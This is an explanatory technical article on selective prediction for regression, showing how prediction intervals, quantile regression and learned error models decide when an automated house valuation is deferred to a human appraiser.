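# Using prediction intervals and learned error estimates to defer unreliable model outputs

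## What it means to defer a prediction

In machine learning, deferring a prediction means withholding a model's output on one input and passing the case to a person, another model or a slower method. This is also called abstention or rejection. Many mortgage lenders, for example, use a statistical model, called an automated valuation model, to estimate a house's price from its location, size and other recorded features. They send an appraiser only where the estimate looks unreliable. Deferral makes sense when a model's errors are larger on some inputs than on others and somebody can do better on the hard cases. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a model to estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, and who should read the unusual images herself.

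Automated valuation appeals to lenders mostly because it is faster and cheaper than manual appraisal. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, a study of flat sales in Oslo, that manual appraisals are often accurate but that no bank can repeat them regularly for a portfolio of thousands of homes. The accounting firm PwC (2026) surveyed 11 of the 20 largest UK mortgage lenders and found that they relied on a model in 23% of new loans to owner-occupiers, up from 11% in 2022. The share was only 3% for new loans to landlords, partly because lenders there also need to know the rent and the condition of the property. Lenders typically exclude unusual properties, then use a confidence score attached to each valuation to decide whether to accept it. According to SAM Conveyancing's *What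 is a Mortgage Valuation?*, a surveyor usually visits the house if the score is low.

### The prediction, the interval and the rule

The setting needs only a little notation:

- x is the input, everything the lender has on record about a house.
- y is the true value, which for a house means the price at which it sells.
- f(x) is the point prediction, the model's single best estimate of y.
- |y − f(x)| is the size of the error, which nobody knows until the house sells.
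- [L(x), U(x)] is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain y with a stated probability such as 90%. Its width is U(x) − L(x).
- g(x) is a score for how far the lender can rely on the output. The rule accepts f(x) when g(x) reaches a threshold τ, and defers otherwise.

Treating the sale price as the true value y is a choice. Gordon, then director of collateral modeling at the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, advised lenders in *Metrics Matter* (2005) to test their models against sale prices where they could, because model values are typically slightly below appraisals. An appraiser who takes over a deferred case also estimates y with some error.

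Three questions about a valuation are easy to confuse: how far off the estimate may be, whether the interval contains the price, and whether an appraisal would be worth its cost. Suppose a model values two flats at 4 million kroner each. The first has an interval from 3.95 to 4.05 million and sells for 4.08 million, which is outside the interval but only 2% above the estimate. The second has an interval from 3 to 5.5 million and sells for 5.2 million, 30% above the estimate. A lender would have wanted an appraisal of the second flat, even though its interval contained the price.

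Rubi and Katz tested how well interval width predicts two kinds of failure, large point errors and interval misses, on 18 tabular datasets. They used the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. Width predicted large point errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. For interval misses the AUROC was 0.38, so misses tended to occur in narrow intervals. This pattern is partly a matter of arithmetic, because their point estimate always lies inside its interval, so the error cannot exceed the width when the interval contains the truth. The results come from one neural network design, and other intervals may behave differently, but they show that a rule built to catch large errors need not catch misses.

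Cost is a further matter, and neither the error nor the interval settles it. If the owner of the second flat wants to borrow 1 million kroner, a 30% error in the valuation hardly changes the lender's risk. Deferral pays when

(expected loss from using f(x)) − (expected loss from using the appraiser's figure) > cost of the appraisal.

*Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) represents all of this with one number λ, the penalty for rejecting a case. The best rule then accepts an input when the expected squared error there is no larger than λ. A single penalty simplifies the mathematics, but it implies that the appraiser is equally useful at every house, which is probably wrong for the cases that matter most.

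### Two meanings of coverage

"Coverage" has two technical meanings in this research. In work on selective prediction, the usual academic name for prediction with deferral, coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. In work on prediction intervals, it is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. (PwC uses the word in an everyday sense, for the share of a lender's business that model valuations reach.) A paper on intervals with deferral needs both quantities, so Rubi and Katz never use "coverage" alone. They call the share of answered inputs the acceptance rate. The other quantity can be called interval coverage.

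Suppose a lender runs its model on 1,000 houses that later sell, and 900 of the prices fall inside their intervals, so interval coverage is 90%. The lender accepts the 600 valuations with the narrowest intervals, an acceptance rate of 60%, and defers the other 400. Of the 600 accepted intervals, 516 contain the price, so coverage is 86% among the accepted houses and 96% among the deferred ones. The 90% is still correct for all 1,000 houses, but coverage is lower among the accepted ones because, in this invented example, narrow intervals miss more often. The lender depends on the coverage among accepted inputs alone, which is called selection-conditional coverage.

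The corresponding figure for point predictions is selective risk, the average loss on the accepted inputs. It should fall as the acceptance rate falls, because the least certain predictions are deferred first, but it can rise for some groups. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted patients' annual medical charges and deferred the cases with the largest estimated variance. As they accepted fewer predictions, the error fell for women, the larger group in the data, and rose for men. They reproduced the effect in an artificial example, where the variance estimate mostly reflected the majority and so deferred the wrong cases in the minority.

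### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

A valuation can be wrong because the price was unpredictable or because the model was poor. Write m(x) for the average price of all houses that share the record x, and σ²(x) for the variance of their prices around that average. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(y − f(x))² | x] = σ²(x) + (m(x) − f(x))².

The term σ²(x) is noise, and it remains even if the model is perfect. Hjort and colleagues mention bidding strategies in the auction before a sale as one source. Two identical flats can sell for different prices because two determined bidders competed for one of them. This is noise uncertainty, often called aleatoric uncertainty.

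The other term is the model's own shortfall, and uncertainty about its size is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. The Oslo data contain 26,362 sales of flats, none of them in Sentrum, the city-centre district of offices and tourist attractions. A model trained on these sales would still return a price for a flat in Sentrum, but we would have little idea how accurate it was. More sales from the district would help, but not if the model had the wrong form, such as a straight line where the price rises along a curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the two cases separate names but count both as epistemic, and "model uncertainty" in the broad sense covers both.

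The usual distinction between reducible model uncertainty and irreducible noise holds only for a fixed set of recorded features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two overlapping classes become separable once a second feature is added, so what had been noise disappears. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, makes the more general point that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

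Valuation models typically lack the floor plan and the standard of the interior, so price differences caused by a new kitchen are noise to the model. An appraiser who visits the house can see the kitchen and account for it. But the appraiser cannot predict the auction any better than the model can, so deferring a house because its auction price may vary widely helps very little. A large σ²(x) is therefore weak evidence for sending an appraiser unless the lender also knows where the variance comes from.

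An interval can also be narrow when the prediction is unreliable. Rubi and Katz regard width as mainly a signal of noise that largely fails to reflect where training data are sparse, so the flat in Sentrum might well get a narrow interval. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and outcome, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data.

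### Exchangeability and the division of the data

Any guarantee about a new house depends on an assumption that links it to past ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data points does not change when their order changes. If someone shuffled the new house in among the old sales, no one could tell from the data which one was new. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, though exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition.

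Suppose the lender has the errors of 99 past valuations, from sales that played no part in training, and then values a new house. If all 100 errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest (leaving ties aside). The probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors is therefore exactly 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, and for any distribution of prices. Conformal calibration, a method for adjusting intervals, uses the same reasoning about ranks.

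The 90% guarantee is an average over houses. Coverage could be 97% in one district and 75% in another, and Hjort and colleagues found that the plain method gave ranges that were too wide in some parts of Oslo and too narrow in others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the average guarantee marginal coverage and contrast it with conditional coverage, which would have to hold for every input x. They give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case.

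Exchangeability can also fail. In a rising market, the latest sale tends to be among the most expensive, so the order of the sales carries information. Deferral causes another failure, because the houses that pass the rule are a selected group and are no longer exchangeable with the full set of past sales.

The argument about ranks also explains why developers divide their labelled data. They fit f to the training set, so its errors on those sales are smaller than its errors on new houses will be, and judging reliability by them would be too optimistic. They use the calibration set, which consists of sales kept out of training, to adjust the intervals and choose the threshold. A threshold chosen because it looked good on the calibration set will look slightly better there than it is, so developers leave a test set untouched until the end and report the results from that set.

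Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared several deferral methods on 69 datasets, using a split of 60% training, 20% calibration and 20% test data. One method learned to predict the size of the model's error from the model's errors on its own training data. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, its acceptance rate was within five percentage points of the target only 8.8% of the time. A variant that learned from errors on held-out folds of the training data met the target in roughly 90% of all experiments. The two figures cover different sets of experiments, so they are only roughly comparable, but Pugnana and colleagues attribute the first method's failure to overfitting.

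The lender can set the acceptance rate without knowing any prices, because it can score any list of houses and see what share would pass. Adjusting an interval does require known prices, since the lender has to see which ones fell outside it. Denis and colleagues therefore set their threshold on a second, unlabelled sample of N inputs, and they prove that the expected gap between the intended and actual rejection rates shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

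For the test set, Gordon recommended sales still in process or too recent to appear in public records, such as those whose loans closed in the last 30 days. A model's vendor cannot have trained on these sales. They are also later than the training data, so they give some check on whether the market has moved. The federal rule *Quality control standards for automated valuation models* now requires US lenders to do random sample testing of the models they use to value a borrower's main home.

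### The reject option, and why regression differs

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer comes from character recognition. Chow (1957) treated the reading of printed characters as a statistical decision and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimal rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Later writers call the field the "reject option" and usually date it from the 1970 paper.

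Chow's problem was classification, where an answer is right or wrong and the natural measure of doubt is the probability of being wrong. Almost no house valuation matches the sale price exactly, so by that standard nearly all valuations are wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues handle this with a tolerance, ε, and the system should reject a prediction that departs from the true relation by more than ε. The tolerance is usually zero in classification but has to be larger in regression, the prediction of a quantity, and the lender must choose it. With a tolerance of 10%, a valuation 11% out counts as just as wrong as one 60% out, so this rule describes a lender's losses poorly.

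The alternative is to use the expected size of the error, as *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) does, rather than draw a line between right and wrong. This also requires choosing how to measure error, since squared errors give a few very bad valuations much more weight than absolute errors do. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two approaches agree on which predictions are least certain, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes", and this is largest where the classifier is least sure.

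Most classifiers already produce a score for each class, and a developer can use the top score as a rough measure of confidence. But a model trained only to predict an average price returns one number, and Shah and colleagues note that there is no direct way to extract the model's uncertainty from that number. The lender has to build a second estimate, either an interval around the price or a prediction of the error.

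## Fitting prediction intervals with quantile regression

With quantile regression, a lender can build a prediction interval from the same past sales that trained the valuation model, by fitting a low price and a high price for each house instead of an average one. In *Quantile Regression*, Koenker and Hallock (2001) credit the method to Koenker and Bassett (1978) and describe it as extending least squares from the average outcome to several points of the outcome's distribution.

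### The conditional quantile and the pinball loss

Let F(y | x) be the share of houses with record x that sell for y or less. The conditional quantile at level β is the lowest price at which this share reaches β:

q_β(x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ β.

If the 95% quantile for a flat is 4.6 million kroner, then 95% of flats with the same record sell for 4.6 million or less. The range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile contains 90% of the prices, so it is the ideal 90% prediction interval. Most records occur only once, so a model has to estimate these quantiles from similar homes.

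A model that minimises squared error learns the average price. To learn a quantile, the developer replaces squared error with the pinball loss, also called the check loss. For a prediction q and a sale price y it equals

- β · (y − q) if the price is above the prediction,
- (1 − β) · (q − y) if the price is below it.

At level 0.9, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. The larger loss for low predictions puts the best q above most of the prices. At level 0.5, the loss is the same in both directions, so the best q is the median.

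The minimum falls exactly at the β quantile, for the following reason. Raise q by a small amount d. For the share F(q) of prices below q, the loss grows by (1 − β)d. For the share 1 − F(q) above q, it shrinks by βd. The expected loss therefore changes by

d · [(1 − β)F(q) − β(1 − F(q))] = d · [F(q) − β].

This is negative when F(q) is below β, so raising q lowers the loss, and positive when F(q) is above β. The loss is therefore lowest where F(q) = β. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, derive the same condition by differentiating the expected loss.

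Suppose ten flats with the same record sold for 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 5.0 million. At level 0.9, the total loss is 1.20 for q = 4.2, 0.90 for q = 4.4, 0.90 for q = 5.0 and 1.10 for q = 5.2. Every value from 4.4 to 5.0 gives the minimum loss, and *quantile methods notes* gives the usual convention of taking the smallest. The tie means that ten sales give very little information about where the 90% quantile lies.

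### From two quantiles to an interval

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, set out the standard recipe, which works with almost any kind of model. For a 90% interval:

1. Divide the sales into training, calibration and test sets.
2. Estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles on the training set, usually by minimising the average pinball loss at each level.
3. For a new house, return the two estimates as L(x) and U(x).
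4. On held-out sales, count the prices below L(x) and the prices above U(x) separately. Each share should be close to 5%.

The separate counts matter because an interval with 1% of prices below it and 9% above it also has 90% coverage. Prices below the interval matter more to a lender, who loses money when a house is worth less than its valuation.

### Quantile regression forests

A regression tree repeatedly splits the training sales by criteria such as whether the floor area exceeds 70 square metres, until each sale is in a small group called a leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the sales with a random subset of features available at each split. An ordinary forest keeps only the mean price in each leaf, while the method in *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) keeps all the prices.

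To value a new flat, the forest passes the flat's record down every tree. If the flat lands in a leaf with 20 past sales, each of those sales gets a weight of 1/20 in that tree and all other sales get zero. The forest then averages the weights over the trees, so a past sale counts for more if it often shares a leaf with the new flat. Finally, it sorts the past sales by price and adds up their weights, starting from the cheapest. L(x) is the price at which the running total reaches 5%, and U(x) is the price at which it reaches 95%.

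This method does not minimise the pinball loss at any step. It uses ordinary trees, which normally choose their splits to predict the mean, so a forest may overlook a feature that changes only the spread of prices. However, the same forest can estimate every quantile level, and the lower bound can never exceed the upper one because the running total never decreases.

Meinshausen compared forests with linear quantile regression and single quantile trees on five small datasets, using 1,000 trees and more than 10 observations per node. No competitor was significantly better than the forests on any dataset. Linear models with interaction terms did surprisingly well at moderate quantiles, but the forests usually did better at extreme ones. In the Boston Housing data, all but 10 of the 506 observations fell inside the forests' 95% intervals. This 98% coverage suggests that the intervals were a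 little too wide. In the data on fuel use in 51 American states, about 10% of observations fell outside the intervals.

Existing software makes quantile regression forests easy to try. *Quantile Regression Forests Prediction Intervals*, a documentation page from the US property company Zillow, fits prediction intervals to up to 1,000 records of California house prices. Meinshausen and Heinze's R package, *quantregForest*, stores one randomly chosen observation per node in each tree rather than all observations. A forest of 1,000 trees therefore still provides up to 1,000 observed values for estimating the quantiles of each prediction.

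### Gradient-boosted trees

A boosted model adds small trees in sequence, each correcting the sum of the earlier ones. To predict the β quantile, a typical implementation starts from the β quantile of all training prices. In each round, it assigns every sale +β if the price is above the current prediction and −(1 − β) if it is below. The sign gives the direction in which to move the prediction to reduce the loss. The implementation then fits a small tree to these values, calculates a correction for each leaf from the remaining errors there, and adds a fraction of that correction to the prediction.

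The tree's splits therefore depend on which side of the prediction each price lies, not on how far away it is. At level 0.95, in a region where the fit is already good, one sale in twenty has the value +0.95 and the rest have −0.05. That one sale accounts for half of the total signal, so a boosted model of an extreme quantile can easily overfit to individual sales.

Boosting normally needs a separate model for each quantile level. A lender who wants a median valuation with a 90% interval trains three models, and nothing in the training ensures that the predicted median falls between the predicted lower and upper bounds.

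Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared several methods for producing 95% prediction intervals on eight public datasets. They counted a method as usable on a dataset only if they found a version whose intervals covered between 92.5% and 97.5% of the validation data. The table gives the results for the tree-based methods, their own neural method (simultaneous quantile regression), and a network that predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

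| Method | Usable on | Boston Housing: average width | Boston Housing: test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted quantile trees | 3 of 8 datasets | 0.75 | 89% |
| Quantile forest | 6 of 8 | 0.37 | 95% |
| Normal distribution | 8 of 8 | 0.55 | 94% |
| Simultaneous quantile regression | 8 of 8 | 0.36 | 92% |

This is weak evidence against boosting. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tuned only the number of trees and the minimum number of examples for a split in the tree methods, but boosting is usually also sensitive to the learning rate and tree depth. They were also testing a method of their own.

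### Neural networks

A single neural network can produce both bounds. Romano and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs, one for each quantile, and trained it on the pinball loss. The outputs share most of the parameters, so one network takes less computation than two separate ones. Adding a third output for the median gives a point prediction from the same model. If f(x) comes from a separately trained model instead, it can fall outside its own interval. The lender needs a rule for such cases, and deferring them seems sensible.

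Simultaneous quantile regression makes the level an input, so the network computes f(x, β). In every training step, the developer draws a new random β between 0 and 1 for each sale and applies the pinball loss at that level. After training, the lender evaluates the network at 0.05 and 0.95 for a 90% interval, or at any other pair of levels, without refitting. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz note that a developer can add this method to an existing network as an extra output layer. Only a tenth of the random levels lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, so a developer who needs very wide intervals may want to draw extreme levels more often.

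A network with fixed outputs is probably the simpler choice if the lender knows it will need only one interval. A network that takes the quantile level as an input is more useful when the levels are undecided, or when someone wants to see the whole distribution of likely prices.

### Choosing the levels and the amount of data

The 5% and 95% levels are a convention. For skewed prices, levels such as 2% and 92% may give a shorter interval with the same 90% coverage, but they leave unequal probability in the two tails. A lender that worries only about overvaluation could fit the lower quantile alone and measure the distance from f(x) down to L(x).

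Extreme quantiles need much more data than the median. With n comparable sales, the standard error of an estimated quantile is roughly

√(β(1 − β)/n) ÷ (density of prices at the quantile).

Quantiles in the tails are hard to estimate because the density there is low. If prices follow a normal distribution, estimating the 95% quantile as precisely as the median takes about 2.8 times as many sales, and the 99.5% quantile takes about 15 times as many. Real prices often have heavier tails, which makes these quantiles even harder to estimate.

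The relevant sample size is the number of similar houses, not the size of the whole dataset. About 1,300 of the 26,362 Oslo sales lie below a well-fitted 5% quantile, but in a district with 400 sales, only about 20 do. The lower bound of a 99% interval is the 0.5% quantile, and only about two of the 400 sales lie below it. The lender does not need a 99% interval to rank houses for deferral. An interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile may rank them more reliably, because more sales determine its ends.

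### Signs of a bad fit

Quantiles that are estimated separately can cross, leaving L(x) above U(x). The interval then has a negative width, so a rule that accepts narrow intervals would accept that house first. Crossing is rare when the levels are far apart, as Romano and colleagues found with 5% and 95%, but it is more of a problem when they are close together. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz report that fitting all levels in one network greatly reduces it. The simplest repair is to sort the predicted quantiles. When Romano and colleagues applied a correction after training, the average width of their networks' intervals fell from 1.49 to 1.41, with about the same coverage. But sorting gives a crossed pair a small positive width, which the rule would still accept, so the lender should probably defer any house whose quantiles crossed.

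When a quantile estimate depends on only a few sales in the tail, it changes noticeably if the developer refits the model with another random seed or on a resample of the data. In a forest, many different houses may get upper bounds drawn from the same few high sale prices. The prices that fall outside the intervals may also be mostly on one side. To reduce these problems, the developer can use less extreme quantile levels, larger leaves or more data.

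A flexible enough model can overfit by pushing both quantiles through every training price, which brings the pinball loss and the interval width to zero. Overfitting shows up as coverage below the nominal level on held-out sales. Across 11 datasets, the uncalibrated networks of Romano and colleagues covered an average of 88.5% of test outcomes at a nominal 90%. That average shortfall is mild, but they cite earlier work by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz in which the coverage of quantile networks ranged from the nominal 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. It helps to stop training when the held-out pinball loss stops falling.

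Forests tend to make intervals too wide instead. In the same experiments, their intervals covered 92.6% of outcomes and were about 50% wider than the networks'. This is probably because a leaf mixes houses with different expected prices, which adds to the apparent spread. Forests can also overfit if the trees grow until each leaf is pure, although Meinshausen found that the minimum node size made little difference.

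A well-chosen loss does not guarantee correct average coverage on held-out sales. Romano and colleagues address this with conformalized quantile regression, which uses a calibration set to correct the bounds. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) report in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that, even with this correction, tree-based intervals stop adapting beyond the range of the training data.

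### Losses that trade width against coverage

Quantile regression never mentions width or coverage in its loss. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, start from the two properties directly and ask for the narrowest intervals that contain a share 1 − α of the outcomes. Their "quality-driven" loss, for a batch of n training examples, is

(average width of the intervals that contain their outcome) + κ · n/(α(1 − α)) · max(0, (1 − α) − coverage)²,

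where κ is a weight that the developer sets. With a target of 90% and a batch of 100, the penalty is 2.8κ at 85% coverage, 0.11κ at 89%, and zero from 90% upwards. The scaling comes from treating the number of captured outcomes as a binomial count, so a shortfall costs more in a large batch, where chance is a poorer explanation for it. Intervals that miss do not count towards the width, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by shrinking them further.

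An earlier method, Lower Upper Bound Estimation, multiplied the width by the penalty instead of adding the two. Its loss is lowest when every interval has zero width, and Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally reached that solution. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, also works poorly with coverage because coverage is a count. Narrowing an interval slightly reduces its width but usually leaves the count unchanged, so the intervals keep shrinking. Pearce and colleagues replace the count with an approximation that changes gradually as an outcome approaches a bound.

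They also train several networks and combine them to account for model uncertainty. On ten benchmark datasets, this gave intervals about 10% narrower than the best earlier method, an ensemble of networks that predict a mean and a variance. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found usable versions of the quality-driven loss on only five of their eight datasets. *Prediction Intervals* (2020) builds on the same loss, and Rubi and Katz still use a variant of it. They warn against switching on the coverage penalty late in training, because the two bounds can then cross and stay crossed.

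The important change for deferral is that the coverage requirement applies to the batch as a whole. In a batch with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual flats, prices might be normally distributed with a spread four times as large for the unusual ones. Correct 5% and 95% quantiles then cover 90% of each kind. The interval widths, in standard deviations of the ordinary flats' prices, are 3.3 and 13.2, with an average of 8.2. Covering 97% of the ordinary flats and 83% of the unusual ones also gives 90% overall, but the widths become 4.3 and 11.0 and the average falls to 7.7. A quality-driven loss favours this second solution, which covers the unusual flats less often and makes them look less different from the rest. The pinball loss does not favour it, because its minimum is the correct quantile for each record separately.

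### Ranking inputs by width

Once every house has an interval, the lender can sort the houses by U(x) − L(x) and defer those with the widest intervals. Meinshausen ordered the Boston Housing observations this way and treats a very short interval as a sign of a reliable prediction. Interval lengths varied greatly within each of his datasets. He notes that ozone levels can be forecast five times as accurately on some days as on others.

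The lender has to decide whether to measure width in kroner or in proportion to the price. A flat with an interval from 3.6 to 4.4 million has a width of 0.8 million, and a villa with an interval from 18 to 22 million has a width of 4 million, but in both cases the upper bound is 22% above the lower one. Ranking by width in kroner therefore tends to defer expensive houses simply because they are expensive. To rank by proportional width, the developer can fit the quantiles to the logarithm of the price and use the difference between the upper and lower quantiles. This works because quantiles, unlike averages, can be converted with any increasing function, so the 95% quantile of the log price is the log of the 95% quantile of the price.

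Sorting by an estimated width also selects for mistakes in the estimate. Some of the narrowest intervals belong to flats with predictable prices, but others belong to flats whose price spread the model underestimated, and those intervals will miss more often. This may partly explain why Rubi and Katz found misses concentrated in narrow intervals, the opposite of what we would expect from the example with unusual flats.

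Even a perfect width reflects only noise uncertainty, so Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz train a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data.

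## Training a model to predict the size of the error

A price interval can be narrow and correct even when the lender's model values the house badly. Suppose houses with a certain record always sell for between £195,000 and £205,000, but the deployed model values them at £250,000. A good quantile model gives these houses an interval about £10,000 wide, so a rule based on width accepts a valuation that is about £50,000 too high. This can happen whenever the interval and the valuation come from different models, for example when the lender buys its valuations from a vendor.

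The lender can address this directly with an error model, which predicts how wrong the deployed model will be on a given house. The lender trains it on past sales and their residuals, y − f(x), which are negative where the valuation was too high. The error model takes as input the record x and often the valuation f(x). The table lists four designs and the ideal output of each for the houses above, in thousands of pounds.

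| Design | Loss | Output | For the houses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance around f(x) | Gaussian likelihood | expected squared error | about 2,500, or 50² |
| Absolute residual | squared or absolute error | typical size of the error | about 50 |
| Signed residual | pinball loss at two levels | range of y − f(x) | −55 to −45 |
| Exceedance | cross-entropy | probability of an error above a tolerance | 100% for a tolerance of 20 |

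All of these leave the deployed model as it is, unlike a gate that the developer trains jointly with the model.

### A network with a mean and a variance

Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, assumed that errors follow a distribution whose spread depends on the input, and fitted it by maximum likelihood. For a normal distribution, the network has one output for the mean, μ(x), and another for the variance, s(x). Apart from a constant, the loss for one sale is

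½ log s(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2s(x)).

The first term penalises a large variance everywhere, and the second penalises a small variance where the error is large. For a given μ, the expected loss is lowest when s(x) equals the expected squared error at x. The variance output therefore includes the model's own error as well as noise. Nix and Weigend demonstrated this on laser measurements, where the only noise was a known rounding error and the error bars showed where the model was misspecified.

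Training the mean and variance together can leave large errors in place, because once the variance has grown to match a large error, training does little to reduce that error. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ(x) is (μ(x) − y)/s(x), so each sale influences the mean in proportion to its error divided by its estimated variance. A house with an error of 50 and a variance of 2,500 has an influence of 0.02, while a house with an error of 5 and a variance of 25 has an influence of 0.2. Under squared error, the first house would have ten times the influence of the second.

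*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) identifies the likelihood loss as the cause and multiplies each example's loss by s(x)^β, treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. With β = 0.5, the two houses above have equal influence. The paper reports considerable improvements in accuracy and likelihood on a range of tasks.

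Nix and Weigend had considered the same reweighting a benefit because it improved generalisation in both of their experiments. The two findings are compatible, since the mean should depend less on sales with large errors if those errors are mostly noise, but more if they come from a poor fit. The loss cannot distinguish these cases early in training.

To predict the error of a deployed model, the developer fixes μ(x) to f(x) and trains only the variance. This also removes the training problem. A network that learns its own mean would predict a mean near 200 and a small variance for the houses in the example, as the quantile model does.

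### A second model for the absolute residual

The developer can instead fit any regression model to |y − f(x)|. Some protein-structure models output an estimate of this kind for each part of the structure. The loss determines which summary of the error the model learns. Suppose nine of ten similar valuations are off by 5 and the tenth is off by 100. A model trained with squared-error loss would predict the mean error, 14.5, and one trained with absolute-error loss would predict the median, 5. A lender that worries about rare large errors should avoid the median, and should be careful about fitting the logarithm of the error, which also gives the largest errors less weight. It could use the pinball loss at a high level, such as 0.95, to estimate a size that the error rarely exceeds.

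A model trained to predict squared residuals estimates the expected squared error, which is used in the optimal rule of Denis and colleagues.

### Quantiles of the signed residual

An absolute residual discards the direction of the error. *Leveraging Error Patterns to Correct Prediction Intervals* (Bonnier, 2023) fits a lower and an upper quantile to the signed residual and adds both to the valuation. In the example, the quantiles are −55 and −45, so the interval runs from 250 − 55 = 195 to 250 − 45 = 205.

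The corrected interval is as narrow as the original price interval, so its width gives no better warning about the valuation of 250. The lender can use a corrected value near 200 or rank houses by the larger distance from f(x) to either bound, which is 55 here. Correction is usually the better choice, because the lender does not need an appraiser for an error whose size and direction it can predict.

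Bonnier gives f(x) to the quantile models as an extra input. The idea comes from residual plots, which statisticians use to look for bias or changing variance by plotting residuals against predictions. He offers no theoretical justification for it. With boosted trees on six datasets, his method's average interval width was 1.10 times the average outcome, compared with 1.57 times for ordinary quantile regression. Both methods covered about 90% of outcomes.

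On 1,460 house sales in Ames, Iowa, the interval widths were 42% and 68% of the average price. However, a bootstrap method that applies about the same margin to every house had a width of 39%. The narrower intervals in Ames therefore probably come from a better central estimate, and they are not evidence that the residual model ranks houses well for deferral.

### The probability of exceeding a tolerance

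A lender that has chosen a tolerance ε can label each past sale 1 if |y − f(x)| exceeded ε and 0 otherwise, then train a classifier to estimate p(x), the probability that the label is 1. The cross-entropy loss is −log p(x) for a sale labelled 1 and −log(1 − p(x)) for a sale labelled 0, and its expected value is lowest when p(x) is the true probability. The output is easy to interpret, for example as a 30% chance that the valuation is more than 10% out. But the labels discard the size of the error, and a new tolerance requires a new classifier. Large errors may also be scarce. If the error exceeds the tolerance in 5% of 2,000 sales, the classifier has only 100 examples of large errors.

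The lender can also calculate the probability from an estimate of the price distribution F(y | x):

P(|y − f(x)| > ε | x) = 1 − F(f(x) + ε | x) + F(f(x) − ε | x).

With a tolerance of 20, the houses in the example give 1 − F(270) + F(230) = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The lender can therefore detect the error even when the price distribution is narrow, as long as it compares that distribution with the deployed valuation. This check takes little extra work for a lender that already has a quantile model, and it works for every tolerance. However, the price distribution must be right where f is wrong.

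A classifier can similarly predict which outcomes will fall outside their prediction intervals. Bonnier fits a classification tree to find inputs for which this happens often. In data on bicycle hire in Seoul, the tree isolated rainy hours with low predicted demand, in which 28.6% of outcomes fell below their intervals. He fitted the tree to the test set and allowed leaves as small as 0.1% of it. The 28.6% could therefore be two hours out of seven, so such a pattern needs checking on new data.

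### Residuals from held-out predictions

An error model should be trained on residuals like those the deployed model will have on new houses, but residuals on the training set are usually smaller. For example, a model might value each house at the price of the past sale closest to it in floor area. For a house in the training set, the closest sale is the house itself, so the error is zero. The last column gives the error when the developer leaves that house out of the training set. Prices and errors are in thousands of pounds.

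| Floor area (m²) | Price | Error in training | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 0 | 3 |
| 71 | 203 | 0 | 3 |
| 73 | 201 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 | 300 | 0 | 80 |
| 155 | 380 | 0 | 80 |
| 162 | 330 | 0 | 50 |

An error model fitted to the training errors predicts zero for every house, while one fitted to the last column predicts larger errors for large houses. Most models overfit less than this valuation model, but a flexible model often shrinks its training residuals most where the data are noisiest, which removes the differences that deferral depends on.

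The developer can set some sales aside for the error model, or use cross-fitting to get a held-out residual for every sale:

1. Divide the training sales into K folds.
2. For each fold, train the valuation model on the other folds and record its residuals on this one.
3. Fit the error model to all the recorded residuals.
4. Train the valuation model on all the sales and deploy it.

With ten folds, Bonnier's method requires 13 model fits: ten for the folds, two for the quantiles and one for the final model. The residuals come from models trained on slightly less data than the deployed one, so they tend to slightly overstate its error. A lender that buys its valuations cannot retrain the model, so it needs to train the error model on sales that the vendor could not have used to train the valuation model. In either case, the sales used to train the error model should be separate from those used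 later to calibrate it.

Pugnana and colleagues found that error models often missed their target acceptance rate when they learned from training residuals. Using training residuals did no harm with linear regression, which overfits much less than boosted trees. In that case, the error model with training residuals ranked first among the methods they compared, though its lead over the cross-fitted version was not statistically significant.

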